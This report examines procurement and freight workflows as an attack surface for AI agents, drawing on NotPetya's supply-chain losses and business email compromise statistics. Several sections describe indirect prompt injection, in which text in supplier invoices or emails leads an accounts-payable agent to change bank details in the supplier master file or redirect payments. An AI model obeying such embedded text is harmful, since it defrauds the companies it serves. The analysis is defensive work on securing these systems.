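# Logistics and procurement systems as an attack surface for AI agents

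## How companies buy, ship and pay, and what AI agents do in that work

A company that buys goods depends on documents from other organizations. Suppliers send quotes, data sheets and invoices. Trucking firms send rates and delivery papers, and ports and customs agencies send notices. For decades, clerks read these documents and typed the relevant parts into an ERP system, the software that holds a company's orders, stock and accounts. Since about 2023, companies have been giving AI agents the reading and some of the decisions that follow from it. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to take actions such as sending mail, changing a record or scheduling a payment.

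False invoices are much older than AI, and purchasing departments have controls against them. Those controls mostly assume that a person reads the document and decides what to do. When an AI agent reads it instead and can act on it, the effect depends largely on which step of the purchase the agent handles and what it is allowed to do there.

### One purchase, from request to payment

Procure-to-pay is accountants' term for the process that runs from requesting a purchase to paying the supplier. *Invoice workflow* (Cooley, 2026), a guide from the software seller Amazon Business, breaks it into six steps: someone files a request, the company approves a purchase order, the goods arrive, the invoice arrives, someone approves the invoice, and the company pays it.

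Suppose a factory needs 1,000 valves. Its purchasing department asks for quotes, picks a supplier and issues a $50,000 purchase order for 1,000 valves at $50 each. When the delivery arrives, a dock worker counts only 950 valves and enters that number in a goods receipt. The supplier's invoice still bills for 1,000.

Before paying, the company checks that the purchase order, goods receipt and invoice agree, which is called a three-way match. Here the receipt shows 50 fewer units than the order and invoice. The company owes $47,500, so the invoice is $2,500 too high, and the software holds it for a person to resolve with the supplier. The software would also hold an invoice that charged $52 per unit instead of $50, unless the company tolerates differences of that size. Cooley also lists missing order numbers and duplicate invoice numbers among the usual reasons for a hold.

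Now the supplier sends a corrected invoice for 950 valves and $47,500, and the figures agree. But the new invoice, or the email it came with, also gives a new bank account. The three-way match can't verify the account, because neither the purchase order nor the goods receipt normally carries the supplier's account number. The invoice fields that Cooley's guide recommends capturing with software include the vendor name, invoice number, unit prices and total, but not bank details. Cooley also recommends a separate check on "correct vendor information", which could cover the account, but doesn't say so explicitly.

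The account number for a payment comes from the supplier master file, the record of approved suppliers and their bank details. If the accounts staff pay only to the account on file, a false number printed on an invoice won't redirect the payment unless somebody also changes the file. After that change, every payment to the supplier goes to the new account until someone notices, and each invoice can still pass the three-way match. Business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over or imitates a business mailbox to redirect a payment, often works this way.

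The match also depends on who writes the three documents. A buyer writes the order, a dock worker writes the receipt and the supplier writes the invoice, so a false figure from one of them can conflict with the other two. But if the order contains an inflated price, the invoice will agree with it, and if the receipt records 1,000 valves when 950 came, an invoice for 1,000 will pass. A company that lets one agent draft orders, post receipts and approve invoices loses much of the match's protection, even though all three documents still exist.

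Companies automate invoice handling because doing it by hand is expensive. Cooley cites Bottomline, a payments software firm, which puts the cost at $12.88 per invoice by hand and $2.78 with automation. At those rates, a company with 5,000 invoices a month would save about $50,000 a month. Both firms sell the automation, so I trust that it saves money more than I trust the amount.

### One truckload

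The valves also have to be shipped. The shipper is the company with goods to move, and the carrier is the company with the truck. Shippers often use a freight broker, a firm that finds a carrier for a load but doesn't move the goods itself. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes how a shipper usually chooses a carrier. The shipper keeps a ranked list of carriers, called a routing guide, and offers each load down the list until one of them accepts. Each offer is called a tender. Carriers turn loads down when they run out of capacity. The alternative is the spot market, where prices tend to be higher than contract rates.

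Suppose a broker takes the valve load for $2,200, finds a carrier that will drive it for $1,900, and keeps the $300 difference. The broker sends the carrier the pickup address and time, the driver collects the pallets, and someone at the customer's dock signs a paper that serves as proof of delivery. The carrier sends it to the broker with an invoice, the broker pays the carrier, and the shipper pays the broker. Much of this goes by email, and the broker may never meet the driver.

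A broker that accepts the wrong carrier for a $1,900 job hands $47,500 worth of valves to a stranger, so the mistake can cost far more than the freight bill. This risk makes double brokering dangerous. A carrier, or someone posing as one, passes a load to another carrier without permission, often under a false identity, and the shipper no longer knows who has the goods.

### How text in a document becomes an instruction

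A language model by itself only produces text. A company's software turns it into an agent by giving it a list of tools, which are named functions with inputs to fill in, for tasks such as looking up an order or updating a supplier's record. When the model writes a request to use a tool, ordinary code carries it out with the login the company gave the agent. The ERP system then records a change from an authorised account, whatever text prompted the request.

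That text reaches the model as one long sequence containing the company's standing instructions, the employee's request, and the supplier's email with its attachment. The model generates its output from the whole sequence. Developers mark off the parts and train models to give the company's instructions more weight than anything in a document, but this is a trained tendency and can fail. With a conventional database, by contrast, a programmer can send the command and the customer's data separately, and the database will then never run the data as a command, no matter what characters it contains. Commercial language models have no equivalent internal barrier, though companies can build limits around them.

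Prompt injection is the placing of text in material an AI reads so that the AI treats it as an instruction. It is "indirect" when the text arrives in a document, email or web page rather than from the user. Indirect injection matters most in purchasing because the attacker doesn't need an account at the company, only an address from which the company accepts mail. Reports of a campaign of such attacks using invoices appeared in October 2026.

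The problem is harder with business mail than with encyclopedia articles, because business mail contains legitimate requests. An invoice is a request to pay, a delivery note may specify which gate to use, and a real supplier sometimes changes banks. An agent that ignored every request could not do the job, so it has to work out which requests the sender is entitled to make. An experienced clerk does this partly from knowledge that isn't in the document.

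Security engineers use the older term "confused deputy" for a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who has none. Norm Hardy coined the term in 1988 for a compiler that had permission to write to a computer system's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the place for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it. An accounts-payable agent that edits the supplier master file on instructions from an email is also a confused deputy. Neither case involves a stolen password, and a log of who logged in would show nothing wrong.

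When a supplier bills for 1,000 valves but delivers fewer, other records can contradict the false quantity on the invoice. Injected text is meant to change what the reader does next, and there may be no second document to check that against.

### Where outsiders' text comes in

Almost every step has an opening of this kind.

| Text from outside | Who writes it | What the company may do as a result |
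|---|---|---|
| Quotes and product data sheets | Would-be suppliers | Choose a supplier, agree a price |
| Emailed orders and booking requests | Customers, or their suppliers | Create a shipment |
| Invoices and covering emails | Suppliers and carriers | Approve and pay |
| Notices of new contact or bank details | Suppliers, or people posing as them | Change the supplier master file |
| Carrier messages | Carriers, or people posing as them | Agree a rate, release a load |
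| Supplier portals and port web pages | Suppliers, ports, terminals | Update fees, dates or stock |

The risk in the last row is less obvious than in the others. A wrong stock or delivery figure can trigger orders, and small swings in demand tend to grow as they move up a supply chain (the bullwhip effect).

C.H. Robinson, a large American freight broker, already has agents at several of these openings. *C.H. Robinson expands AI into ocean, air & customs* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the agents check terminal websites daily for fee changes, watch email for fee notices, and sort more than four dozen types of customs document from shippers, carriers and government agencies. They also handle ocean and air bookings, which come from the customer's suppliers rather than the customer. One customer might have 50 suppliers, according to Mike Neill, the company's technology chief, so the agents read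 mail from firms that C.H. Robinson may have no contract with.

According to Neill, the company spent about ten years on digital forms and data links for bookings but automated only about 5% of requests. Agents have automated more because they can take bookings in whatever format suppliers send. That flexibility also lets outsiders send text that a form would have rejected.

Purchasing departments have even more unstructured text. Vladimir Keil, chief executive of the purchasing start-up Lio, estimated in an October podcast that about 80% of the real work happens outside the ERP system, as 鲍 recounts in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. In Keil's example, the system might show $8,000 spent on aluminium, but that purchase could have involved 30 meetings, 500 emails and 20 spreadsheets. Keil's company sells a product to fill this gap, but most people who have worked in an office will find his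 description plausible.

### What companies have handed over

Nearly all the public figures come from firms that sell the service or the software. They are decent evidence that agents now read large numbers of documents from outsiders, but much weaker evidence of how often the agents make mistakes. They include no data on how the agents perform under attack.

Freight has the most detailed numbers. C.H. Robinson (2025) reported more than 30 agents and over 3 million automated tasks by June 2025. One agent read emailed tenders and their attachments and created 5,500 truckload orders a day, taking about 90 seconds for each. Another set more than 3,000 pickup and delivery appointments a day. A third read carriers' emails and posted their available trucks to the system that matches trucks with loads. In March 2026, C.H. Robinson (2026) reported hundreds of agents, with tasks that included securing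 capacity, handling documents and invoicing. A separate C.H. Robinson release also lists proof of delivery for smaller shipments that share a truck.

The change in speed is clearest in price quotes. C.H. Robinson's staff used to answer about 60% of customers' price requests, and an agent now answers each one in 31 seconds, according to chief executive Dave Bozeman in Fortune's *AI is handling 100% of C.H. Robinson's customer quotes* (2026). For ocean and air freight, Salivio reports more than 80,000 AI quotes to more than 3,600 customers by November 2026. An ocean quote that used to take two or three days now takes two or three minutes.

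The boldest claim concerns 4PL, in which a customer hands the running of its transport operation to an outside firm. In June 2026, C.H. Robinson (2026) announced that its technology was "autonomously handling" 92% of its 4PL shipments across the whole truckload sequence, from order creation through tendering, routing, delivery and exceptions to carrier payment. The release doesn't give the number of shipments behind the percentage. It also doesn't define "autonomously", so it is hard to know whether, for instance, a person still releases the payments in batches.

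Other firms are building similar tools but have published fewer figures. According to S&P Global (2025), project44 and FourKites have built sets of agents for shippers, and WiseTech Global, whose software many freight forwarders use, was developing agents for customs, tracking and accounting. Maersk launched an AI customs tool in June 2025. Ezaki and colleagues report that project44 released the first commercial agents for finding carriers in 2026. In February of that year, Flexport (2026) announced an agent that looks for mistakes in a company's past customs filings and helps the company recover refunds.

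Automated negotiation with suppliers has a longer history. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* reports that Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and that around 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because a human buyer would have cost more than the talks could save. Walmart tried a chatbot on 100 of these smaller suppliers. It reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%, with average savings of 1.5% and 35 extra days to pay, according to figures ProcureCon Supply Chain repeats from the same publication. Walmart later used the chatbot to negotiate transport rates.

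That pilot came before the current generation of language models. Liang and Xu (2026) write in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart has since deployed language-model agents from the vendor Pactum across thousands of suppliers, and that Boeing and BP use rival tools, though they mainly cite the vendors' own websites. Pactum advertises more than 50 large customers with $55 billion of "spend under management", and more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations at Honeywell. The $55 billion presumably includes spending that its agents have not negotiated. Vertice (2026), which sells an agent for buying software, claims more than 4,000 negotiations over $500 million of spending, or roughly $125,000 each.

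Figures for invoices are harder to find. In July 2026 Procurify, which sells purchasing software to mid-sized companies, added three agents to complete what *Procurify Deploys Fully Agentic Procurement Platform to Eliminate Manual Buying Processes* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes as a fully agentic platform. C.H. Robinson's releases mention invoicing and carrier payment but give no count of either. The missing figures matter because a mistake at this step can cause a company to pay out money in error.

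### What the agents may do alone

Published accounts differ on how much freedom the negotiating agents have. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) groups Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone together as companies whose AI negotiators handle real contracts with binding terms, and says governance is still catching up. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT's logistics research centre (MIT CTL), distinguishes between the three. Walmart's AI negotiates restocking terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, while at Maersk a human expert approves the final agreement, and Vodafone's system is only semi-autonomous.

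Companies usually limit what an agent can do alone and have people handle the rest. Pactum's customers set rules and thresholds before a round of negotiations, and anything outside them goes to the buyer's team. Liang and Xu list approval rules, databases for verifying costs, and human sign-off as other common safeguards. Keil said that at Lio, a person at first approves every move the agent proposes. Customers then raise the amount it may negotiate alone from thousands of dollars to tens or hundreds of thousands, while engineers stay involved in supply contracts worth hundreds of millions.

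Keil also argued that an imperfect agent carries almost no risk on purchases below $50,000, because without it nobody would negotiate them at all. That seems right about the price, but it ignores what else the agent can access. A spending limit would catch a large order but not a change of bank details or a confidential quote forwarded to the wrong address. An agent with a $5,000 limit can therefore do more than $5,000 of damage if it can also edit the supplier master file.

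C.H. Robinson's executives have described the human role differently. In the June release, Jordan Kass, the head of its 4PL business, promised a system that repairs itself "without an alert or a human noticing a problem first". Three months later, Bozeman (2026) wrote in *AI is powerful. Human expertise makes it matter* that closed ports, new tariffs and lost capacity still require human judgment. Both texts are marketing, and each could be true of different shipments. The division of work is clearer in customs, where agents sort documents, extract data and look for missing items, while licensed staff concentrate on validation and compliance. The agents' work has cut processing time by 23%.

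A stricter approach takes the decision away from the language model. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, regard brokers built on language models as vulnerable to prompt injection from carrier messages, and they let a fixed formula set the price. In its basic form the broker's offer is

offer = floor + t^(1/β) × (target − floor)

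where t runs from 0 at the start of the talks to 1 at the deadline, and β sets how quickly the broker gives way. They calculate β as 3 divided by the gap between floor and target in percent. With a floor of $1,800 and a target of $2,000 the gap is 11.1% and β is 0.27, so the broker offers about $1,815 halfway through and about $1,935 when nine-tenths of the time has gone. The language model only translates between these numbers and ordinary English.

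Nothing a carrier writes in an email can change the target or the ceiling, but the model could still misread the carrier's price. The three experiments, which total 115,125 simulated negotiations, compare bargaining results and don't test the design against injected text. The formula controls only the rate, so if the same agent can also approve a new carrier or change where the payment goes, those powers need separate limits.

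## NotPetya, Maersk and the losses that spread through supply chains

In June 2017 the NotPetya malware, spread through an update to a Ukrainian tax program, brought Maersk, the world's largest container shipping company, to a halt. AI played no part in the attack, but it is still the best-studied case of how losses spread when a company in the middle of many supply chains can no longer take orders, move goods or send bills. The attackers got in through a supplier that their victims had little choice but to trust, and a company whose AI agents read outsiders' documents has a similar problem.

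### The poisoned update

Most companies operating in Ukraine used an accounting program called M.E.Doc because the government required vendors to report their taxes with it. Hackers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, planted a backdoor in the program and used it on 27 June 2017 to release destructive software, later named NotPetya. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020, revised 2021), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, identifies the intended victims as Ukrainian banks, firms and government offices. Multinational companies also used M.E.Doc in their Ukrainian subsidiaries, and the malware spread through their internal networks to the rest of the world.

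NotPetya moved between computers without anyone opening a file. Microsoft had already fixed the main flaw it exploited, but the malware could collect passwords from a single computer without the fix and use them to enter computers that had been fixed. Many firms reportedly put off such fixes for fear of breaking other software, so a company could have installed the update that carried NotPetya but not Microsoft's fix.

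The attackers aimed to paralyse the networks and used a ransom note as a disguise. Infected screens showed a demand for Bitcoin, as in ordinary ransomware, but the attackers had no system for keeping track of the decryption codes, so a victim who paid could not expect to get any files back.

### Maersk without computers

Maersk lost the systems it used to take bookings and run its terminals. At its terminals in the Port of New York and New Jersey, the computers, phones and gate system shut down, and workers switched to paper. The cranes were undamaged, but a terminal needs its software to match each truck at the gate with the right container among thousands.

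Accounts differ on how many ports this affected. Maersk's port business, APM Terminals, ran 76 terminals at the time, and the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware* describes all 76 as affected. The journalist Andy Greenberg, who wrote the most detailed history of the attack, counted 17. The larger number seems to be the size of the business, mistaken for the size of the damage. (The company listed 74 terminals at the end of the year.)

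Over ten days Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications. By luck, a blackout had taken its office in Ghana offline when the malware spread, and the data that survived there allowed Maersk to restore its networks. Crosignani and colleagues, who take the Ghana account from Greenberg, conclude that a company should keep at least one backup site offline at all times.

Volume fell by only 20% in the meantime, because staff handled the remaining 80% by hand. This was a lot of work, since a single container can involve up to 30 parties, who may communicate up to 200 times, as chairman Jim Hagemann Snabe wrote in Maersk's *2017 Annual Report*. He was complaining that shipping was still largely manual and based on paper, but this may also have helped during the outage, since people who still work partly on paper can fall back on it more easily.

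In August 2017, Maersk estimated that NotPetya would cost it $200–300 million. In its annual report the following February, it narrowed the range to $250–300 million and said the vast majority of the loss fell in the third quarter at Maersk Line, its container shipping business. The loss was less than 1% of the group's $30.9 billion revenue but large compared with its underlying profit of $356 million.

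A cyberattack that disrupts invoicing can drain a freight forwarder's cash, because the forwarder still has to pay its carriers for moving goods it can't yet bill for. Operating cash flow at Damco, Maersk's freight forwarding business, fell from $4 million in 2016 to minus $101 million in 2017, and Maersk gives NotPetya's temporary effect on Damco's operations and invoicing as a reason.

### What the other companies lost

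Crosignani and colleagues searched company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles for listed companies that NotPetya had hit directly. They excluded firms in Ukraine and Russia, and others for which they had no supply chain data, which left eight companies.

| Company | Reported cost | What stopped or slowed |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million | Drug manufacturing, research and sales |
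| FedEx | $400 million | Deliveries and invoicing at its European business, TNT Express |
| Maersk | $300 million | Bookings and terminals |
| Mondelez | $180 million | The food company's global logistics |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | Production, shipping and invoicing at several sites |
| Nuance | $92 million | Dictation and transcription for hospitals |
| Beiersdorf | $43 million | Email, with some sales delayed by a quarter |
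| WPP | $15 million | Limited damage at the advertising group |

The losses total about $1.8 billion, and the two transport companies, Maersk and TNT Express, account for nearly two-fifths of that. TNT Express took longer to recover than Maersk. Six weeks after the attack, it was still using manual processes, and its customers were still waiting for some services and invoices. WPP suffered less damage because it had never fully integrated its systems.

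### How the losses reached customers

These are the costs the eight companies reported for themselves. Crosignani and colleagues studied what happened to the companies that bought from them. They used FactSet Revere, a database of almost a million relationships between customers and suppliers, most of them large listed companies, to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight. They then added company accounts for 2014 to 2018, which gave them data on 15,781 companies.

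Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares two changes over time. In their example, two American firms of similar size both make medical equipment. One ships with Maersk and the other with Evergreen Marine, which has no subsidiary in Ukraine in the example and so escapes the attack. If the first firm's profits fall by more than the second's after June 2017, the extra fall is the estimated effect of depending on Maersk. Across the whole sample, the calculation is

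profit ratio = α + β × (After × Affected) + company effect + peer-group effect + error

The profit ratio is operating profit divided by total assets. "After" is 1 in 2017 and 2018 and 0 in earlier years, and "Affected" is 1 for a customer of one of the eight companies. The company effect removes lasting differences between firms, and the peer-group effect removes whatever happened in a given year to all firms of the same industry, country and size. β measures the extra change among the affected customers.

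Comparing the eight victims with other companies would have been less convincing than comparing the victims' customers with other companies, because firms with poor security might also be badly run in other ways. A customer's own security had little to do with whether its shipping line had a Ukrainian office, and profits at the affected customers and the comparison firms followed similar paths before the attack.

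The estimate of β was −1.3 percentage points. The median company in the sample earned 5% on its assets, so a drop of that size would reduce the earnings of a company with $1 billion of assets from $50 million to about $37 million. The result hardly changed when the comparison firms were limited to those with a supplier in the same industry as one of the eight. The estimated drop ranged from 1.0 to 1.5 points across five versions of the calculation.

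A quarter of a year's profit is a surprisingly large loss from a stoppage that often lasted three or four weeks, especially as the estimate covers 2017 and 2018 together. Fixed costs can explain some of it, because a firm without parts still pays rent and wages. The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error of 0.6 points implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 2.5 points, which ranges from a very small loss to half of a typical firm's profit.

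From this result, Crosignani and colleagues calculate that the customers lost $7.3 billion, four times the $1.8 billion that the eight companies lost. The fourfold figure is the study's best-known finding and remains in the version published in the Journal of Financial Economics, but it is less reliable than the regression estimate it is based on. The $7.3 billion is almost exactly 1.3% of the customers' annual operating profit, which is roughly $560 billion in the summary statistics. But the regression measured a fall equal to 1.3% of their assets, which total about $9 trillion. Taken literally, that would be a loss of nearly $120 billion a year.

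That can't be right either. The economists' own post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), gives $10 billion as the estimated damage from the whole attack. The regression counts every company equally, but a few giants hold most of the assets, so heavy losses at smaller customers could produce the average even if the giants lost very little. The 2020 draft of the study gave a much larger dollar loss than the revision, which also suggests that the result depends heavily on the conversion to dollars. Crosignani and colleagues call their $7.3 billion estimate conservative, and it may be, but "four times" is best read as "probably more than the direct losses".

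### Who suffered most, and what they did next

The number of alternative suppliers made a large difference. The profit ratio fell by 2.9 percentage points among customers with one to four suppliers in the same industry as the company that was hit, but did not measurably fall among those with five or more. A second test used the supplier's research spending as a share of sales to measure how specialised its products were. The profit ratio fell by 1.7 points when that share was above the median. The fall was 0.4 points when the share was below the median, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

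In the data Crosignani and colleagues studied, the losses spread only one step down the supply chain, to the eight companies' direct customers. They found no significant effect on those customers' own customers, or on the eight companies' suppliers, which could still deliver or find other buyers.

Cash and credit helped contain the damage. Affected customers used up cash and borrowed more, drawing down an extra 4.5 to 8.4 percentage points of their credit lines in the American bank data. Banks judged them riskier and charged them higher interest, though they kept paying as reliably as other firms. The study detected no cuts to their staff or investment. NotPetya struck during an economic expansion, and outside Ukraine the banks that supplied the credit were working normally. The economists point out in their blog post that an attack that also disabled banks could have been much worse.

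Kotidis and Schreft (2025), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, studied a later attack that forced a technology provider for banks offline for several days. Its customers had trouble sending payments through it. Banks with no direct exposure then ran short of cash because money they expected did not arrive, and they had to borrow or use their reserves. Continuity plans at the banks and the provider cut the effect on payments by more than half, which is an important difference from parts and shipping.

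NotPetya also changed whom companies bought from. Within six months, affected customers had formed 13–15% more new relationships with other suppliers in the stricken company's industry than comparison firms had. In 2018 they also ended more relationships in that industry than comparison firms did, but the difference disappeared when Crosignani and colleagues excluded the suppliers NotPetya had hit. Customers with four or fewer suppliers accounted for most of the change. Affected customers seem to have found a replacement first, to keep production going, and left the old supplier once they safely could. A supplier that stops for a few weeks can therefore lose customers a year later, and the $1.8 billion excludes any such losses that came after the companies had reported their costs.

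### Jaguar Land Rover and the stoppages of 2026

The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) suffered a cyberattack in 2025. Its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), dated 2 September, said that JLR had shut down its own systems to limit the harm, and that this had severely disrupted production and sales. Its main British plants stopped production for around five weeks. Output fell by nearly 5,000 vehicles a week, with a modelled weekly loss of £108 million in fixed costs and lost profit, according to ITPro.

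Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports an estimate by the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents. The centre put the attack's cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6–2.1 billion. It counted more than 5,000 affected organizations. DW quotes the centre as saying that the attack "appears to be the most economically damaging cyber event ever to hit the UK".

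More than half of the £1.9 billion loss fell on JLR itself, and the rest on its supply chain and on local economies that depend on car production, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *JLR & Production Resilience*. Other organizations therefore lost less than £950 million between them, or under £190,000 each on average, though some came close to running out of money. By this measure, the outside losses were smaller than the victim's own, the reverse of the NotPetya result. But comparing the two results can't establish whether supply chains amplify losses, because they measure different things. The centre modelled the cost to one country from lost output, repairs and disruption, while Crosignani and colleagues compared the profits of large listed customers around the world with those of similar firms.

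Suppliers came through NotPetya largely unharmed, but they were among the main victims of the JLR attack, probably because a firm that makes parts for one carmaker can't easily sell them to another. Late payments made their losses worse. On 25 September, JLR reported that it had increased its computing capacity for invoicing and was working to clear a backlog of payments to suppliers. Some suppliers were therefore still waiting to be paid for parts they had already delivered, while new orders had stopped.

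London Business School's *The new cybersecurity imperative* reports that suppliers further up the chain also had cash-flow crises, and that the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to steady the supply chain. JLR's revenue for the quarter fell 25%, and it booked an exceptional cost of £196 million for the incident. That is far below its share of the £1.9 billion, presumably because the exceptional cost covers the response to the attack but not the lost profit on cars JLR didn't build.

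Stoppages continued in 2026, and most have no good cost estimate yet. One exception is the grocery group Ahold Delhaize, where an attack in October took down the websites and apps of its five American chains and disrupted online orders and deliveries, though the shops stayed open (Topping, 2026, *Ahold Delhaize cyber incident disrupts grocery orders across the East Coast*). The company expects to lose €200–250 million of fourth-quarter sales and has lowered its forecast for the year (Kovacs, 2026, *Grocery Giant Ahold Delhaize Estimates Financial Toll of October Cyberattack*). That figure measures lost sales rather than lost profit, so this was a much smaller event than JLR's.

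The closest parallel to Maersk came on 4 December, when Transnet, South Africa's state-owned logistics company, detected malicious software in one of its terminal operating systems. It isolated the system as a precaution, which disrupted all five of its container terminals. *Supply chain backlogs amid Transnet security incident* (Malinga, 2026) reports that Transnet declared force majeure, which excuses a company from contracts it can't fulfil because of events outside its control. The Durban Gateway Terminal, which another operator runs, was unaffected (allAfrica, *South Africa*, 2026). *Cyberattacks hit global companies from factory floors to IPO* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Transnet expected all five terminals to be fully working on 7 December, while the battery maker LG Energy Solution had restarted only seven of its 15 plants after a company-wide shutdown.

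Stanciuc (2026), in *Attacks on US firms have moved from stealing data to stopping production*, sees a trend in cases like these. The trend may be real, but a company can hide a data theft much more easily than a closed port. Nobuo Miwa, who runs a Japanese security firm, told Reuters that only "a tiny fraction" of attacks becomes public, and stoppages are probably overrepresented in that fraction.

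### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

The strongest reason for discussing NotPetya and AI agents together is that M.E.Doc's users could not sensibly refuse its updates, just as a purchasing department can't refuse invoices. *Cyberattacks in supply chains* (Zhang, Ba and Li, 2026) compares seven major incidents and describes how the attackers in each one exploited trust in an outside party to get past defences against strangers. A supplier's email is trusted in the same way, and an agent has to read it to do its job.

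A software update is a program that a computer runs once it accepts it, whereas text in an invoice does harm only if an agent follows it and has a tool to act on it. The M.E.Doc update gave the attackers a foothold from which they could take over whole networks. An agent that can only read invoices and flag errors gives an attacker very little, even if it treats everything it reads as true. A malicious invoice becomes more comparable to the M.E.Doc update as the agent's permissions grow.

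The compromised M.E.Doc program infected most companies operating in Ukraine, whereas a false invoice normally reaches only the company it was sent to. A weakness in an agent product that thousands of companies rent from the same vendor would be closer to M.E.Doc in reach. Education has recently seen the effects of similar concentration. A single breach of Canvas, the learning platform that many American universities use, affected close to 9,000 institutions in May 2026, according to Stanciuc, though the attackers took data and didn't send false instructions.

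The lesson about shared systems applies well to AI agents within a company. WPP lost little because its systems were separate, and the Durban Gateway Terminal kept working because Transnet didn't run it. An agent with one login for orders, appointments and carrier payments combines tasks that different clerks used to do with separate passwords. C.H. Robinson's 4PL technology covers every step from order to carrier payment, but it is not public whether its agents share permissions across those steps.

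The finding about alternative suppliers should hold whatever the cause. A factory that can't get valves suffers whether malware, a fire or a confused agent stopped the supplier, and it suffers more if nobody else makes them. But it is doubtful that a deceived agent would stop a supplier for three weeks. A criminal would most obviously want an accounts-payable agent to send a payment to the wrong account, as in business email compromise, which leaves the goods moving and the customers unharmed. The fourfold figure doesn't apply to that kind of theft, so multiplying fraud losses by it would be a mistake.

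NotPetya's most destructive features have no close equivalent in a deceived agent. The malware copied itself from computer to computer and made the data on each one unusable. Injected text changes what one agent does with the tools it already has. It would spread only if that agent passed it on and the next agent also obeyed it. Researchers have studied such chains mainly in simulations.

A deceived agent could be harder to deal with than NotPetya in one respect. Everybody at Maersk knew within hours that something was wrong, and wiping and reinstalling the machines was an exhausting but clear remedy. A false bank account in the supplier master file looks like every other entry. Restoring last month's backup would remove it, but would also remove a month of genuine orders and receipts. Somebody would have to work out when the trouble began, then go through the agent's changes one by one.

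A company might well switch the agent off while it did so. JLR and Transnet both shut down systems themselves as a precaution, and much of the disruption followed from that decision. An agent could therefore cause a stoppage without destroying anything, if the company stopped trusting it and had no other way to do the work.

Maersk was able to handle 80% of its volume manually during the NotPetya outage. C.H. Robinson's agent was creating 5,500 truckload orders a day in 2025. If a person needed five minutes for each, a day's orders would take about 460 hours, or 57 people working eight-hour days. C.H. Robinson may have those people, since it employs thousands who know freight. A firm that had let its clerks go after automating would have to find people who knew its customers during the emergency.

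## What crime reports show about invoice and payment fraud

Tricking companies into paying the wrong bank account was a large criminal business before AI agents handled invoices. In complaints to the FBI, victims reported losing about $3.05 billion to business email compromise (BEC) in 2025. Together with records from banks, insurers and finance departments, these complaints give a fairly good picture of how criminals get false payments approved and how much they usually take.

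### How the deceptions work

In the simplest version, a criminal poses as an executive, such as the chief executive, and emails accounts payable telling them to pay an invoice that day. The clerk takes the email itself as approval, so a rule that senior managers must sign off large payments doesn't help much. Checking for a purchase order would expose the fraud, but many companies pay for legal advice, consulting or software without one.

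A criminal can also pose as a supplier, using a copied letterhead and an email address that differs from the real one by one or two characters. This fools a clerk who checks only that the name looks familiar. The three-way match should stop a bill for valves that nobody ordered. It gives less protection against a bill for services, because no dock worker counts them and writes a receipt.

A criminal who has taken over a supplier's real mailbox can send emails that pass sender checks and can copy genuine order numbers, amounts and names from old messages. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), which draws on American insurance claims, describes attackers who use a stolen email chain to pose as a supplier and persuade the customer to change the bank account on an invoice. Mail filters have trouble with these messages because they contain no malware or malicious links.

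In most supplier fraud, criminals get the money by having the supplier's bank details changed. This is called mandate fraud in British statistics. A rule that staff pay only to the account on file doesn't prevent it because, as in the valve example, the criminal gets the file changed first.

Criminals often combine these methods. In January 2026 the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), an American professional body, surveyed 465 corporate finance staff about the previous year. One respondent quoted in AFP (2026) said that a scammer had taken over a key supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which the company processed "in the normal way with all approval steps". The scammer also asked for a change of bank details, and somebody entered the new details before the treasury department could confirm them.

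Staff at another company phoned to confirm a client's new bank details, but they called the number in the fraudulent email. A call-back is useful only if the number comes from somewhere other than the message. The company avoided a loss by luck. Its system failed to update the account properly, so the first payment went to the right place. When the criminal demanded payment again, the company sent a wire transfer, which came back because the criminal's account couldn't accept wires. Staff spoke to the real client only after that.

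AFP found that BEC affected 74% of organizations in 2025, though this includes attempts that failed. Criminals seem to pose as suppliers more often than as executives. In AFP's survey covering 2024, 60% of organizations had encountered false suppliers, 49% false executives, and 63% someone posing as another third party. Supplier impersonation is the type that matters most for AI agents, because companies are giving agents suppliers' mail to read.

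### What the FBI counted

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from victims and publishes yearly totals. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) ranks business email compromise (BEC) second by losses, behind investment fraud, which accounted for $8.6 billion. The last column shows the mean loss per BEC complaint, calculated from the report's totals.

| Year | BEC complaints | Reported losses | Mean loss per complaint |
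|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Complaints rose by 16% in 2025 and losses by 10%, so the average loss per complaint fell for the second year in a row. ScamWatchHQ mistakenly divides the 2025 losses by the 2024 complaint count and gets an average of about $140,000, which makes it look as if the typical theft is growing.

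Even the correct mean overstates the typical theft, because a few very large losses pull it up. The median BEC victim loses $50,000 directly to criminals, according to Verizon. The median cost of a claim, which can include the response to the incident, is in the mid-$50,000s, and the occasional claim reaches $10 million. If the FBI's complaints had the same $50,000 median, the smaller half would total at most $620 million, and the larger half would account for at least 80% of all losses.

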